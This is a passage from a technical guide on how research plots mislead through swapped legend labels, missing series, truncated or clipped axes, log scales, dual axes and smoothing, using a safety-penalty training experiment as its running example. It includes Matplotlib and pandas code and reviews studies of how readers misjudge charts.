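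A search produces false alarms, because random numbers have legitimate uses, such as estimating confidence intervals. It also misses a lot of invented data. The preset decay curves in *PRBench*, for example, came from an ordinary formula, which needs no random-number generator and may have no telltale name. Another script may also have written invented values to the CSV earlier, in which case the plotting script reads the file normally and contains nothing suspicious. The search therefore has to include every script that wrote a file between the raw log and the plot. If nobody can say which scripts those were, it's safer to delete the intermediate files and rebuild the figure from the raw log.

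## Swapped legends and missing or mislabeled series

A plotting script can read the right file and draw every value in it but still put the wrong name on each line. Suppose the team now keeps both runs in one results file, with the baseline labeled `standard` and the other run labeled `penalty`. The script below plots both runs and includes the data, so anyone can run it.

```python
import pandas as pd
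import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

df = pd.DataFrame({
    "run": ["standard"] * 5 + ["penalty"] * 5,
    "step": [100, 200, 400, 800, 1600] * 2,
    "rate": [0.42, 0.31, 0.22, 0.15, 0.12,
             0.40, 0.27, 0.18, 0.38, 0.09],
})

fig, ax = plt.subplots()
for _, run in df.groupby("run"):
    ax.plot(run["step"], run["rate"])
ax.legend(["Baseline", "With safety penalty"])
fig.savefig("compliance.png")
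```

The script runs without errors but swaps the two names, because two lines of code that each look reasonable put the runs in different orders. The `groupby` function in pandas, a Python library for working with tables, splits the rows by run and sorts the groups by name by default. The script therefore draws `penalty` before `standard`, even though the file has them the other way round. The legend matches names to lines by position, and its first name is "Baseline", so the penalty run gets that label.

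The Matplotlib documentation discourages this way of making a legend because only the order connects names with lines, and the order is easy to mix up. It remains common in scripts because it is short and still works.

If the results file had called the baseline `baseline`, alphabetical order would have matched the list and the plot would have been right. Renaming a run in the evaluation code can therefore swap the legend labels even if the plotting script hasn't changed. As pandas' *Group by* explains, the option `sort=False` keeps the groups in the order they first appear. That fixes this plot, but whether the legend is correct then depends on which run's rows come first in the file.

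### The swapped plot

| | Baseline, step 800 | Baseline, step 1600 | Penalty, step 800 | Penalty, step 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plot | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Swapped plot | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

In the swapped plot, the baseline seems to spike at step 800 and then finish at 0.09, while the penalty run falls smoothly to 0.12. A reader would conclude that the penalty makes training steadier but leaves the model slightly more compliant at the end. Both conclusions are backwards, and a team investigating the spike would look for its cause in the wrong run.

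Every plotted number is still correct. The figure and the table contain the same ten values, so their minimum, maximum and average also match. Even at each individual step, both contain the same two values, such as 0.15 and 0.38 at step 800.

To catch the swap, a check has to keep each value together with its name and confirm that the figure and the table agree for every name at every step. Here the figure shows 0.38 for Baseline at step 800 and the table lists 0.15, so the check fails, correctly. The check has to cover every name because a swap may affect only a few lines. If two lines out of ten have exchanged labels, someone who checks one line at random has only a 20% chance of picking one of them.

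The names in the table must also come from somewhere other than the plotting script. The results file uses `standard` for the baseline, so the checker has to translate the name. If it copies the translation from the script and the script has the names swapped, the figure will pass despite the error. The run's training settings are a better source because they record whether the run used a penalty.

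### Binding each name to its data

The safer version sets the label in the same call that draws the line:

```python
names = {"standard": "Baseline", "penalty": "With safety penalty"}
colours = {"standard": "tab:blue", "penalty": "tab:orange"}

fig, ax = plt.subplots()
for key, run in df.groupby("run"):
    ax.plot(run["step"], run["rate"],
            label=names[key], color=colours[key])
ax.legend()
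fig.savefig("compliance.png")
```

Each time through the loop, `groupby` gives the script a run's name and rows, and the script uses the name to look up the label and colour. Matplotlib stores the label with the line, and `ax.legend()` without a list reads it from there. Sorting now affects only the order of the legend entries. If the file contains a run that isn't in the dictionary, the script stops with an error instead of plotting it under another run's name. The dictionary can still be wrong, but it keeps all the mappings in one place, where a person can read them in a few seconds.

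The plotting library seaborn, which is built on Matplotlib, can match names to lines itself. In `sns.lineplot(data=df, x="step", y="rate", hue="run")`, the `hue` argument tells seaborn to take both the lines and their names from the `run` column. The legend then shows the column's raw values, "standard" and "penalty", so the next line of the script often replaces them with `ax.legend(["Baseline", "With safety penalty"])`. This call assigns names by order, so they can again be swapped. Seaborn also draws a shaded confidence band around each line by default, and Matplotlib counts the band as an item to label. The two names can therefore end up on one run's line and the same run's band, leaving the other run unnamed. It's better to rename the values in the column before plotting.

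Newer versions of the libraries prevent some of these mistakes. According to Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.11.0*, giving a single line a list of several labels now raises an error. A script must also pass the lines and their labels to the legend either both by position or both by keyword. These rules cover only the number and form of the arguments, so putting two names in the wrong order still does not raise an error. For bar charts, the same release adds a more useful function, `grouped_bar` (Matplotlib, 2026). It accepts a dictionary that stores each series under its name, so a script no longer needs a separate list of labels.

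### Missing series and leftover names

Lists of labels are especially risky when a series disappears. Suppose someone adds a filter to the first script to keep only the runs called `baseline` and `penalty`. No run in the file is called `baseline`, so only the penalty run is left. The legend list still has two names, but Matplotlib matches names to lines in order and ignores the extra name. The figure therefore shows only the penalty run, labeled "Baseline".

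A series can also disappear without a filter. If a run's name is blank in the table, pandas leaves out its rows by default when grouping by name. This could happen if the team's script looks up run names in a settings file and one run is missing from it. Matplotlib leaves any label that starts with an underscore out of the automatic legend, so a run called `_penalty_v2` is still plotted, but its line has no name.

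A legend can also keep a name after its series has been removed. Many scripts store run names in a *categorical* column, which keeps a list of allowed values separately from the rows. Filtering removes rows but leaves the list unchanged. *Geopandas and Categorical Legends* demonstrates this with a map of New York. The script selects three of the city's five boroughs, but the legend still shows five colours. The pandas function `remove_unused_categories` removes the unused values from the list.

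Before version 3.0, pandas kept an entry for each unused category by default when grouping by a categorical column, but it now leaves them out. A list of labels written for the old output can therefore be one name too long, and if the extra name isn't the last, the names after it end up on the wrong lines.

Legend entries can also exist without any data behind them. An example in Debian's *legend_guide.py*, a copy of Matplotlib's legend tutorial, creates a red patch labeled "The red data" and displays it in the legend of an empty plot. Hand-made entries like this can be useful, for instance to explain what a dashed line means. But if an agent builds the whole legend this way, the labels aren't linked to the plotted lines, and the legend will look the same whatever the script draws.

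A leftover legend entry is a visible clue that a series is missing. When Liu and colleagues had a model delete series from correct charts, they told it to leave the old legend entry in place as a realistic symptom of the bug. A reader who counts the lines and the names will notice the difference, unless two lines coincide and look like one. But if the filter has removed both the line and its name, the figure looks complete, and the reader needs a list of the intended runs to see that one is missing.

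### Colours that change between panels

Most plotting libraries also assign colours by position. By default, Matplotlib draws the first line in each panel in blue and the second in orange. This causes trouble when a figure has several panels and one legend.

Suppose the team adds a second panel that shows how often each model refuses harmless requests. The penalty run's evaluation finished first, so its rows come first in that panel's data. If the script draws the runs in that order, the baseline is blue in the left panel and orange in the right, and a shared legend can be correct for only one panel. Readers who apply the left panel's colours to the right panel will attribute the baseline's refusals to the penalty run.

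The seaborn documentation warns about this problem when using its tool for building grids of panels. If a plotting function chooses colours from the data in each panel, the script must ensure that all panels use the same assignment. One solution is a dictionary that maps each run name to a colour, as in the corrected script. A list of colours doesn't help, because seaborn assigns its entries by position. `relplot` draws all the panels in one call and keeps the colours consistent automatically.

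A categorical column also keeps colours consistent across panels, because every panel gets the same list of runs, including any that have no data there. Those unused runs add extra names to the legend, but removing them from one panel may shift the colours of the remaining runs. If a dictionary assigns each run a colour, the team can remove the unused names without changing the other runs' colours.

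### Swapped labels and swapped data

Two lines can also carry each other's data while all the labels in the script are where they should be:

```python
(_, baseline), (_, penalty) = df.groupby("run")
ax.plot(baseline["step"], baseline["rate"], label="Baseline")
ax.plot(penalty["step"], penalty["rate"], label="With safety penalty")
```

`groupby` returns the penalty run first, so the variable called `baseline` holds the penalty run's values. The plotting lines still look exemplary because each sets its label next to its data. With a call to `ax.legend()`, this script produces the same picture as the faulty script at the start of the section, including the colours.

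Liu and colleagues count swapped labels and swapped series as separate flaws in their benchmark. None of the seven models fully repaired more than 67.5% of the charts with swapped labels unless it was told what the flaw was. The two flaws need repairs in different places. The first script needs its names changed because its data are right, but this one has the wrong variables and needs to select each run by name, as in `baseline = df[df["run"] == "standard"]`.

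Suppose someone fixes the swap in this script by exchanging the two labels instead of the variables. The plot is now correct, but `baseline` still holds the penalty run. If a later line subtracts the final baseline value from the final penalty value, it gives 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03, and the paper will report that the penalty raised harmful compliance by three percentage points when it actually lowered it by three. If a colleague later corrects the variables, the exchanged labels will make the plot wrong again.

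Printing what each variable holds just before the script draws it distinguishes the two faults. The baseline should start at 0.42, so if `baseline` starts at 0.40, the data are swapped. The swap may have happened earlier, in the script that wrote the results file. The figure and the results file then agree on every name and value, and only a comparison with the raw log will show the error.

Swapping the line colours usually doesn't fix swapped legend labels. An ordinary Matplotlib legend copies each colour from its line, so each line keeps its wrong name after the colours change. Liu and colleagues' instructions for creating swapped labels warn that swapping the colours as well would make the chart truthful again, but that is true only if the legend has its own colours, as hand-made entries do.

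### Names written on the lines

Some figures have no legend and label each line directly with its name. Readers then don't have to match colours, which helps when a figure has eight lines in similar shades or is printed in grey. Direct labels also prevent confusion when colours change between panels, provided that every panel has its own labels. If a line is missing, there is no legend entry left for it, although its name may still appear in the plot.

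Whether direct labels prevent swaps depends on where the script gets the text and its position. Inside the loop of the corrected script, this line takes both from the same run:

```python
ax.text(run["step"].iloc[-1], run["rate"].iloc[-1], names[key])
```

If the script takes the names from a list in a fixed order, direct labels will be wrong in the same way as the legend. They may even be more convincing, because a name that touches a line looks like part of the data. A wrong dictionary or swapped variables will also produce wrong labels, whether the script prints them in a legend or beside the lines.

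Labels with typed-in positions can end up beside the wrong line when the data changes, a fault that legends don't have. Suppose the team's first attempt at the penalty run ended at 0.14, and an agent placed the label "With safety penalty" at that height. In the new data the line ends at 0.09, but the label stays at 0.14, where the nearest line is now the baseline at 0.12. Even if the positions come from the data, the two lines end only 0.03 apart, so the labels may overlap. The team could put them at step 800 instead, where the lines are 0.23 apart.

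## Axes that mislead: wrong labels, cut ranges and unannounced log scales

A plot can mislead through its axes even when every value and line name is correct. Each axis has a label, a unit, two limits and a scale, such as linear or logarithmic. The plotting script can set all of these without changing the data, so a check that compares only the plotted numbers with the results file will miss errors in them.

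### Wrong names and units

The team's results file stores harmful compliance as a fraction, such as 0.12. If the script labels the axis "Harmful compliance (%)", the baseline seems to end at 0.12%, or about one request in 830, although the model complied with about one in eight.

Matplotlib can add the percent signs itself, but it has to know which number stands for the whole:

```python
from matplotlib.ticker import PercentFormatter

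ax.yaxis.set_major_formatter(PercentFormatter())        # 0.12 becomes 0.12%
ax.yaxis.set_major_formatter(PercentFormatter(xmax=1))  # 0.12 becomes 12%
```

The first version assumes that the whole is 100, which is wrong for fractions, so it shows rates 100 times too low. The opposite mistake, multiplying by 100 twice, would put the baseline at 1,200%, and someone would notice at once. When the plot shows a harmful behaviour, people are therefore more likely to miss the unit error that makes the model look safer.

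Changes in a percentage cause a similar confusion. A fall from 12% to 9% is a fall of three percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. An axis labelled "Reduction (%)" could show either number.

The label can also name the wrong quantity, a flaw that Liu and colleagues list separately in their benchmark. This easily happens when an agent reuses an old plotting script and changes the column but not the label. Suppose it plots the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, under the label "Accuracy". Loss falls when training goes well, so a successful run looks like a model getting steadily worse. Most researchers would question that plot, but they would be less likely to question a training loss labelled "Validation loss", the loss on data kept out of training. Both normally fall, though only the validation loss would show that the model has started to memorise its training data.

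A checker can sometimes spot a wrong label from the range of values. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a value of 2.3 on an axis labelled "accuracy" must be something else, such as loss. If the plotted loss values are all below 1, the range doesn't reveal the error, and the checker has to look up which column the script plotted.

### Bars that start above zero

A *truncated axis* is a value axis that doesn't start at zero. Suppose the team draws the two final compliance rates as bars on an axis that starts at 0.08. The baseline's bar runs from 0.08 to 0.12 and the penalty run's from 0.08 to 0.09, so the baseline's bar is four times as long, although its value is only 1.33 times as large.

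Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on graphics, proposed a measure of this exaggeration called the *lie factor*:

lie factor = (size of the effect in the graphic) / (size of the effect in the data)

The size of an effect is the change divided by the starting value. From the penalty run to the baseline, the data rise by (0.12 − 0.09) / 0.09, or 33%, while the bars grow by (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.01, or 300%. The lie factor is 300 / 33.3 = 9, compared with 1 for an accurate bar chart.

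If the axis starts at *t* and the first value is *a*, the formula simplifies to *a* / (*a* − *t*). The second value drops out, and the lie factor grows as the start of the axis gets closer to the first value. If the comparison goes from the baseline to the penalty run instead, the lie factor is 0.12 / 0.04 = 3, so anyone who quotes a lie factor should give the direction. The formula also assumes that one rule converts all the values into lengths, which was not true of some charts at OpenAI's GPT-5 launch.

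*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces an extreme example from Fox News. A tax rate rises by 4.6 percentage points, or about 13%, but the second bar is six times as tall as the first, giving a lie factor of about 38.

Bars need a zero baseline because readers compare their lengths (Lumley, 2021). In *The missing $30,000*, the statistician Thomas Lumley criticises a New Zealand government chart of a pay offer to nurses because its bars left out the first 30,000 dollars. One commenter pointed out that the chart made the offer to health care assistants look like a rise of more than 30%. Lumley allows an occasional exception when the natural "zero" is another number, so a bar showing the ratio of two rates could start at 1, which means no difference.

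Matplotlib starts the y-axis of an ordinary bar chart at zero by default, so a truncated axis usually comes from an explicit command such as `ax.set_ylim(0.08, 0.13)`. An agent might add that line because the user asked for a clearer difference between the bars. Searching the script for `set_ylim` will find most truncated axes.

Truncated bars are common in human work too. Teng-Jui Lin and Markita Landry analyzed 3,387 life-science papers, as reported in Nature (2024). Of the 88% that contained a bar chart, 29% had at least one that distorted the data, most often through a non-zero baseline or a mistake with a logarithmic axis. Helena Jambor, a data-visualization scientist, found some of the conclusions a bit alarmist, because two scientists discussing such a chart might still understand each other.

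### How truncation affects readers

Expertise seems to protect readers less than Jambor's argument suggests. In five studies by Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after the researchers taught participants about it, and skill at reading graphs didn't predict how strong it was. PhD students in quantitative fields were also susceptible. They were slightly more resistant than humanities students, but only when neither group had been warned.

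Correll and colleagues tested whether a cut axis misleads readers less in line charts than in bar charts. In their first experiment, 40 people saw bar and line charts whose axes started at 0, 25 or 50%. They rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how fast they were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36 points. The researchers found no significant difference between bars and lines.

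They then marked the truncation on bar charts, either with a break in the axis and bars or by fading the bars out at the bottom. Neither method reliably reduced the exaggeration among 32 people, although a sample that small could miss a modest benefit. In the last experiment, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They estimated the change equally well at every level of truncation but still rated it as more severe when the axis was more truncated, so getting readers to look at the numbers is not enough to remove the visual impression.

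Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, found less reason for concern about truncated axes in line charts. They showed 247 people in the United States a line chart of an invented bird population that had grown by about 16%. People who saw a truncated axis estimated the growth about 9 percentage points higher than those who saw a full one. The researchers report that this effect disappeared once they accounted for graph literacy.

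Their figures don't support that. The second statistical model let the effect of truncation vary with graph literacy, so its main estimate of 5.7 points applies only to someone who scored zero on the literacy test. The model adds about 2 points for each correct answer, so for a person with the average score of 1.7 it gives 5.7 + 1.7 × 2, or about 9 points, the same as before. Their finding about opinions is more convincing. On a five-point scale, people's judgement of the trend changed by 1.86 points depending on whether the accompanying story described the bird as endangered or as a pest. Truncation changed it by about 0.25.

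Truncating an axis doesn't harm every comparison. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, asked people to compare pairs of bars, and truncation had little or no effect on how well they judged which pair had the larger gap. Cutting the same amount off every bar leaves the gaps in the same order. People did much worse at judging which pair had the larger percentage change when the cut was deep enough to make the visible lengths suggest the wrong pair.

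The baseline run illustrates such a reversal. Its compliance falls by 26% from step 100 to step 200 (0.42 to 0.31) and by 20% from step 800 to step 1600 (0.15 to 0.12). If the bars start at 0.08, their visible lengths shrink by 32% and 43%, so the later fall looks proportionally larger. Long and Kay's algebra shows that, for these four values, the order flips when the axis starts above about 0.049.

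### When to leave out zero

A zero baseline is often the worse choice for line charts. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart tweeted by *National Review* that plotted global temperature on an axis starting at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which squashed decades of warming into an almost flat line. They also quote Tufte's advice to choose a baseline that shows the data in a time series. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading statistics, argue that a line chart's axis doesn't need to include zero because a line shows values by its position, not by an amount of ink.

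A truncated line chart therefore isn't wrong in the way a truncated bar chart is. Readers may still misjudge the change, since truncation exaggerated it as much in line charts as in bar charts in the experiment. Correll and colleagues conclude that no range is neutral and that the designer has to decide how large a meaningful difference should look.

Sampling error is a reasonable guide for the two final compliance rates. If the team sends 500 requests to each model and treats them as independent samples, the difference of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.07. The data are compatible with no difference, yet when the axis starts at 0.08, one bar is four times as long as the other. Because both models received the same requests, a paired analysis might narrow the interval. To show the two rates close up, the team can draw them as points with error bars, which make readers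 less likely to compare lengths.

A loss curve that falls from 2.31 to 2.25 would look almost flat on an axis starting at zero, so a narrow range is fine as long as the tick labels are readable. If a script removes the labels to make the figure look cleaner, readers can no longer tell a large fall from a tiny one.

### Limits that hide data

A *clipped axis* has limits that cut off some of the data. Suppose the team's script contains `ax.set_ylim(0, 0.35)`. The penalty run's line leaves the top of the plot at about step 740 and comes back at about step 880, so the peak of 0.38 at step 800 is missing. An attentive reader will see that the line goes off the plot, but can't tell whether it reached 0.36 or 0.90. If the script draws only points, without a line, the spike disappears.

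Bars hide clipping even better. The values 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38 would all become bars that stop at 0.35, and they would look equal.

Some scripts set the axis limit at a high percentile of the data so that a few extreme values don't flatten everything else. This can be sensible for noisy measurements, but a sudden failure in training also produces extreme values, and they may be the most important ones in the plot.

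Matplotlib keeps the hidden values in the figure object, so a short check can find them:

```python
low, high = sorted(ax.get_ylim())
for line in ax.get_lines():
    y = line.get_ydata()
    hidden = y[(y < low) | (y > high)]
    if len(hidden) > 0:
        print(line.get_label(), hidden)
```

With a limit of 0.35, the check prints 0.42 for the baseline, and 0.40 and 0.38 for the penalty run. The horizontal axis needs the same check, because a right-hand limit of 700 would cut the last two evaluations from the plot.

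AI models often miss these faults in an image. Wu and colleagues asked 26 models to choose the better of two charts, one of which had a single planted flaw, and counted an answer only if the model gave it again when the charts were swapped. The models caught faulty axis scaling least often, in 27.7% of pairs on average, although Gemini 3 Pro caught it in 92.9%.

Liu and colleagues use "axis truncation" to mean an axis limit that clips at least one value, but most writing about charts uses it to mean an axis that doesn't start at zero. A model asked to check for truncation might therefore look only at the bottom of the axis, so anyone asking it to look for clipped values should describe the problem in full.

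### Log scales

On a *log scale*, equal distances stand for equal ratios. The distance between two values *a* and *b* is proportional to log(*a* / *b*), so the step from 0.1 to 0.2 is as long as the step from 0.2 to 0.4.

The baseline's compliance falls by 0.20 between steps 100 and 400, from 0.42 to 0.22, but by only 0.10 between steps 400 and 1600, from 0.22 to 0.12. On a log scale the two falls look almost equal, because the first divides the rate by 1.91 and the second by 1.83. A reader who mistakes the axis for a linear one would think the model improved by nearly the same amount in both periods.

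The log scale also makes the spike in the penalty run look less alarming and the benefit of the penalty look about twice as large. On a linear axis that just fits the data, the jump from 0.18 to 0.38 takes up 61% of the height and the final gap between the runs takes up 9%. On a log axis, the jump takes up 49% and the gap takes up 19%.

Readers can recognise a log scale from three tick labels. If 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are evenly spaced, the axis is logarithmic. With only two labels they can't tell, so the axis label or caption should name the scale. A program can read the scale from the figure object with `ax.get_yscale()`.

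Bars on a log scale have no natural baseline, because zero lies infinitely far down the axis. The script has to start them at some positive number, and that choice determines how their lengths compare. If the bars for 0.12 and 0.09 start at 0.01, their lengths have a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. If they start at 0.08, the ratio is about 3.4 to 1. The true ratio of the values is about 1.3 to 1. No baseline makes the lengths proportional to the values in general, but plotting the values as points instead of bars avoids the problem.

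Line plots are also affected because a log axis has no zero. A model that complies with none of the harmful requests has a rate of 0, the best possible result, which can't be shown on that axis. By default, Matplotlib replaces the 0 with a tiny positive number, so the line drops off the bottom of the plot. With another setting, Matplotlib omits the point.

A log scale is often the only readable choice for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. If a plot compares models trained with 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, a linear axis squeezes all but the largest into a thin strip at the left. A log scale also suits questions about growth rates. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, note that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line that bends only when the growth rate changes.

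### How log scales affect readers

Most of the experiments on this question used COVID-19 graphs and members of the public. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents the country's total deaths on either a linear or a log scale and asked in which of two successive weeks deaths had risen more. Their regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group and 41% of the log group answered correctly. For an invented infection, which participants could not have followed in the news, the shares were about 92% and 10%.

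Guessing would have given 50%, so the people with the log graph were not just confused. Most of them probably assumed that the steeper part of the curve showed the larger increase, which is true on a linear axis but not always on a log one. The question suited the linear graph because it was about absolute numbers, so the result doesn't show that linear graphs are better for judging how fast something multiplies.

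*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found the reverse for that kind of task. Log scaling helped participants anticipate exponential growth at rates of around 31%, and the range of the vertical axis no longer affected their predictions. The two results are consistent if readers do best when the scale suits the question.

It is much less certain that the scale changes people's opinions. Romano and colleagues report effects on worry and on support for several policies, but none of these differences reached the usual 5% significance threshold without control variables. One of those variables was how well people had understood the graphs. The scale had itself changed that understanding, so controlling for it can create a difference that the scale didn't cause. Sevi and colleagues found essentially no difference in support for confinement among 2,500 Canadians who saw a linear graph,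 a log graph or none, but support was already very high, which left little room for a graph to raise it.

Researchers read log axes more often than most of these participants do, so they probably make fewer mistakes. But they can only correct for a log scale if they know the axis uses one.

### Steps and dates read as text

A script can create a log scale by accident. The team may have extracted the step numbers from folder names such as `step_800`, which would make them text unless the script converts them. Matplotlib treats text as categories and spaces the labels equally, in the order they first appear. Because the team's steps double each time (100, 200, 400, 800, 1600), equal spacing puts them where a log scale would.

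The period from step 800 to step 1600 takes up 53% of the width on a linear axis, but 25% with equal spacing. Equal spacing therefore makes the early improvement look slower than it was, and makes the long final stretch, in which the penalty run recovers from its spike, look short. It could still be a good choice for these steps, but the script should keep the steps as numbers and call `ax.set_xscale("log")`, so that the scale is deliberate and a step of 1200 would be plotted in the right place.

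If the script also sorts the text alphabetically, 1600 again moves to second place. Labels can also end up out of order when an evaluation is missing. If the first run drawn has no result for step 400, Matplotlib adds that label after 1600 when it reaches the second run. The second line then runs to the far right for step 400 and doubles back for step 800. This zigzag is easy to notice, unlike equal spacing in the right order, which looks normal.

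A chart that reached a wide audience in February 2026 had a misleading date axis. The economist Paul Krugman used it to argue that Kevin Warsh, soon to be nominated as chair of the US Federal Reserve, changed his views on monetary policy for political reasons. The chart came from Neil Dutta, who had apparently asked Claude to score how strongly Warsh's statements favoured tight monetary policy and to plot the scores by date. According to the blog post *Plotting via Claude*, Claude seems to have treated dates such as "2006-10" as categories and spaced them evenly.

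The chart therefore hid a gap of several years after Donald Trump, in his first term, passed Warsh over for the job. Krugman told his readers that they could find the gap if they looked carefully at the labels. The blogger replotted the points against real dates, which made the gap obvious. The individual scores were not the problem, and the blogger thought even the original chart supported Krugman's point. But anyone who used the chart's shape to judge how quickly Warsh's views had changed would have been relying on a false timeline.

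Converting the columns prevents both faults:

```python
df["step"] = df["step"].astype(int)
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format="%Y-%m")
```

Printing `df.dtypes` before plotting shows whether a column holds numbers, dates or text. In a finished figure, the reader can compare the spacing of the tick labels with the differences between their values.

### Two axes in one plot

Some plots have a vertical axis on each side so that two quantities can share a panel. Suppose the team plots the penalty run's harmful compliance on the left axis and its refusals of harmless requests on the right. From the first evaluation to the last, compliance falls from 0.40 to 0.09, while these refusals rise from 0.01 to 0.05. If the left axis runs from 0 to 0.4 and the right from 0 to 0.05, the overall fall and rise each cover about 80% of the height. This makes the penalty seem to do as much harm as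 good, although compliance fell by 31 percentage points and refusals rose by only four.

The lines also cross. The crossing point has no meaning, because changing the range of either axis moves it, but readers tend to look for one. Both quantities here are shares of requests, so they could use a single axis. If the units differ, two stacked panels with the same steps along the bottom are usually easier to read. A team that keeps two axes should at least print each axis label in the colour of its line, so that readers don't take values from the wrong axis.

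Separate panels can also mislead if their ranges differ. By default, `plt.subplots(1, 2)` in Matplotlib gives each panel a range that fits its own data. If the baseline falls from 0.42 to 0.12 in the left panel and a larger model falls from 0.42 to 0.36 in the right one, both lines run from the top of the panel to the bottom, even though the first fall is five times the second. The option `sharey=True` gives the panels the same range and makes the difference visible. Separate ranges are reasonable when one panel's values are so small that a shared range would flatten them, but the caption should mention them because people comparing neighbouring panels often don't read each panel's tick labels.

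## Smoothing and downsampling that hide instability

A plotted line may not show the values in the log, even when the axes and labels are correct. *Smoothing* replaces each value with a mixture of nearby ones, and *downsampling* draws only some of the values. Both are useful for long, noisy training curves, but they can also hide a short collapse, which may be the most important event in the run.

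### An average that reverses the two runs

Training curves are often smoothed with an *exponential moving average* (EMA), in which each smoothed value mixes the new point with the previous smoothed value. For raw values y₁, y₂ and so on, and a weight w between 0 and 1, the rule is

m_t = w·m_(t−1) + (1 − w)·y_t

A larger w smooths more. The calculation starts from m₀ = 0, which biases the early values towards zero. With w = 0.6, the penalty run would start at 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and end at 0.20, so its harmful compliance would seem to rise. Plotting tools usually correct for this by drawing m_t / (1 − w^t), which brings the first point back to 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.40.

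| Harmful compliance at step | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, raw | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Baseline, smoothed | 0.420 | 0.351 | 0.284 | 0.223 | 0.178 |
| Penalty, raw | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Penalty, smoothed | 0.400 | 0.319 | 0.248 | 0.309 | 0.214 |

Smoothing shrinks the jump at step 800 from 0.20 to 0.06 and makes the penalty run end above the baseline. The last evaluation has a weight of only 43% in the final smoothed value of 0.214. The spike has a weight of 26% and contributes almost 0.10 of that value. A reader would underestimate the spike and conclude that the penalty run ended worse than the baseline, when it ended better.

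A gentler setting wouldn't have helped much. For these runs, any weight above about 0.13 reverses the final order.

An EMA also lags behind the data. On a steadily falling curve it trails by about w / (1 − w) points, which is 1.5 points at w = 0.6 and 99 points at w = 0.99. This lag makes a falling curve look too high, especially when the run is improving quickly. The EMA is computed per logged point, regardless of how many steps separate the points, so the same weight smooths over ten times as many steps in a run logged every tenth step as in one logged every step.

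On a long loss curve, strong smoothing removes short spikes almost completely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, shows a one-step spike in its largest model's loss, from a normal level of 0.89 to 1.07. An exponential moving average with w = 0.99 would rise by less than 0.002. Half of that model's spikes in the first phase of training lasted four steps or fewer.

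Losing such spikes from a loss curve may do little harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training another large model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and barely affect the model, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. The team can't tell whether its own spike was narrow, because it ran no evaluations between steps 400 and 800 or between 800 and 1600. The high compliance could have lasted a few steps or more than a thousand.

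### Moving windows and their edges

A *moving average* takes the plain mean of a fixed number of neighbouring points. With a window of three, the averages for the penalty run are 0.283, 0.277 and 0.217. Each is lower than the one before, so the smoothed line no longer shows the spike.

The curve also depends on where the script plots each average. If it plots them at the middle of their windows, they line up with the data, but the curve stops at step 800 because the last point has no right-hand neighbour. If it plots them at the end, as `rolling(3).mean()` does in pandas, the curve reaches step 1600 but lags behind the data. It then ends at 0.217 for the penalty run and 0.163 for the baseline, which again puts the two runs in the wrong order.

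Some code fills in the missing ends of a smoothed line. NumPy's `convolve` function with `mode="same"` treats the values beyond each end of the data as zeros, so a three-point average of the penalty run would start at (0 + 0.40 + 0.27) / 3 = 0.22, a little over half the true value of 0.40. Smoothing is often the cause of a sudden bend at the very start or end of a smoothed line.

A wider window can hide a much longer event. *Visualizing trends*, a textbook chapter, smooths the Dow Jones stock index for 2009, when the market fell about 27% in three months. The daily values drop below 7,000, but the 100-day average never goes far below 8,000 and doesn't show a later dip in July.

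A running median, which takes the middle value of each window, is even less sensitive to spikes. On an otherwise level curve, it removes any spike or dip that fills less than half the window. *K2-Horizon* uses a median over 201 steps in one of its loss plots, enough to erase a 100-step collapse, but also draws the loss at every step in grey behind the smoothed curve.

### When one collapsed run disappears into the mean

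Researchers often train the same model several times with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and plot the average. Suppose the team trains five penalty models. Four end with a compliance of 0.05, and the fifth collapses and ends at 0.55. The mean is 0.15, so the penalty looks mediocre, although it worked well four times and failed badly once. A band of one standard error around the mean runs from 0.05 to 0.25, well below the failed run's 0.55. The median is 0.05, the same as if the fifth run had also succeeded.

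Averaging across runs also hides spikes that every run has, if they occur at different steps. If each of the five runs jumps by 0.20 at a different evaluation, the mean never rises by more than 0.04.

The plot becomes more misleading if the team stops the collapsed run early. Pandas skips missing values by default when it calculates a mean, so from that step on the script averages only the four good runs. The line drops from 0.15 to 0.05, which looks like progress. Printing the number of runs in each average would show that one had dropped out.

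Averaging over runs can hide even frequent collapses. In one setting of *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), which trained small networks by reinforcement learning without correct answers, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. An average over all 42 would not describe either the collapsed runs or the others.

In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about a well-known pattern. When researchers train language models on reasoning problems, accuracy seems to level off as the models' outputs become less varied. The pattern is striking in the average of 12 of their runs, but they warn that individual runs can look markedly different and that averaging can make a weak or inconsistent trend appear robust.

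Drawing every run as a thin line behind the mean solves most of these problems. If there are too many runs to draw individually, a band from the lowest to the highest value still shows that at least one run failed.

### Points that never reach the plot

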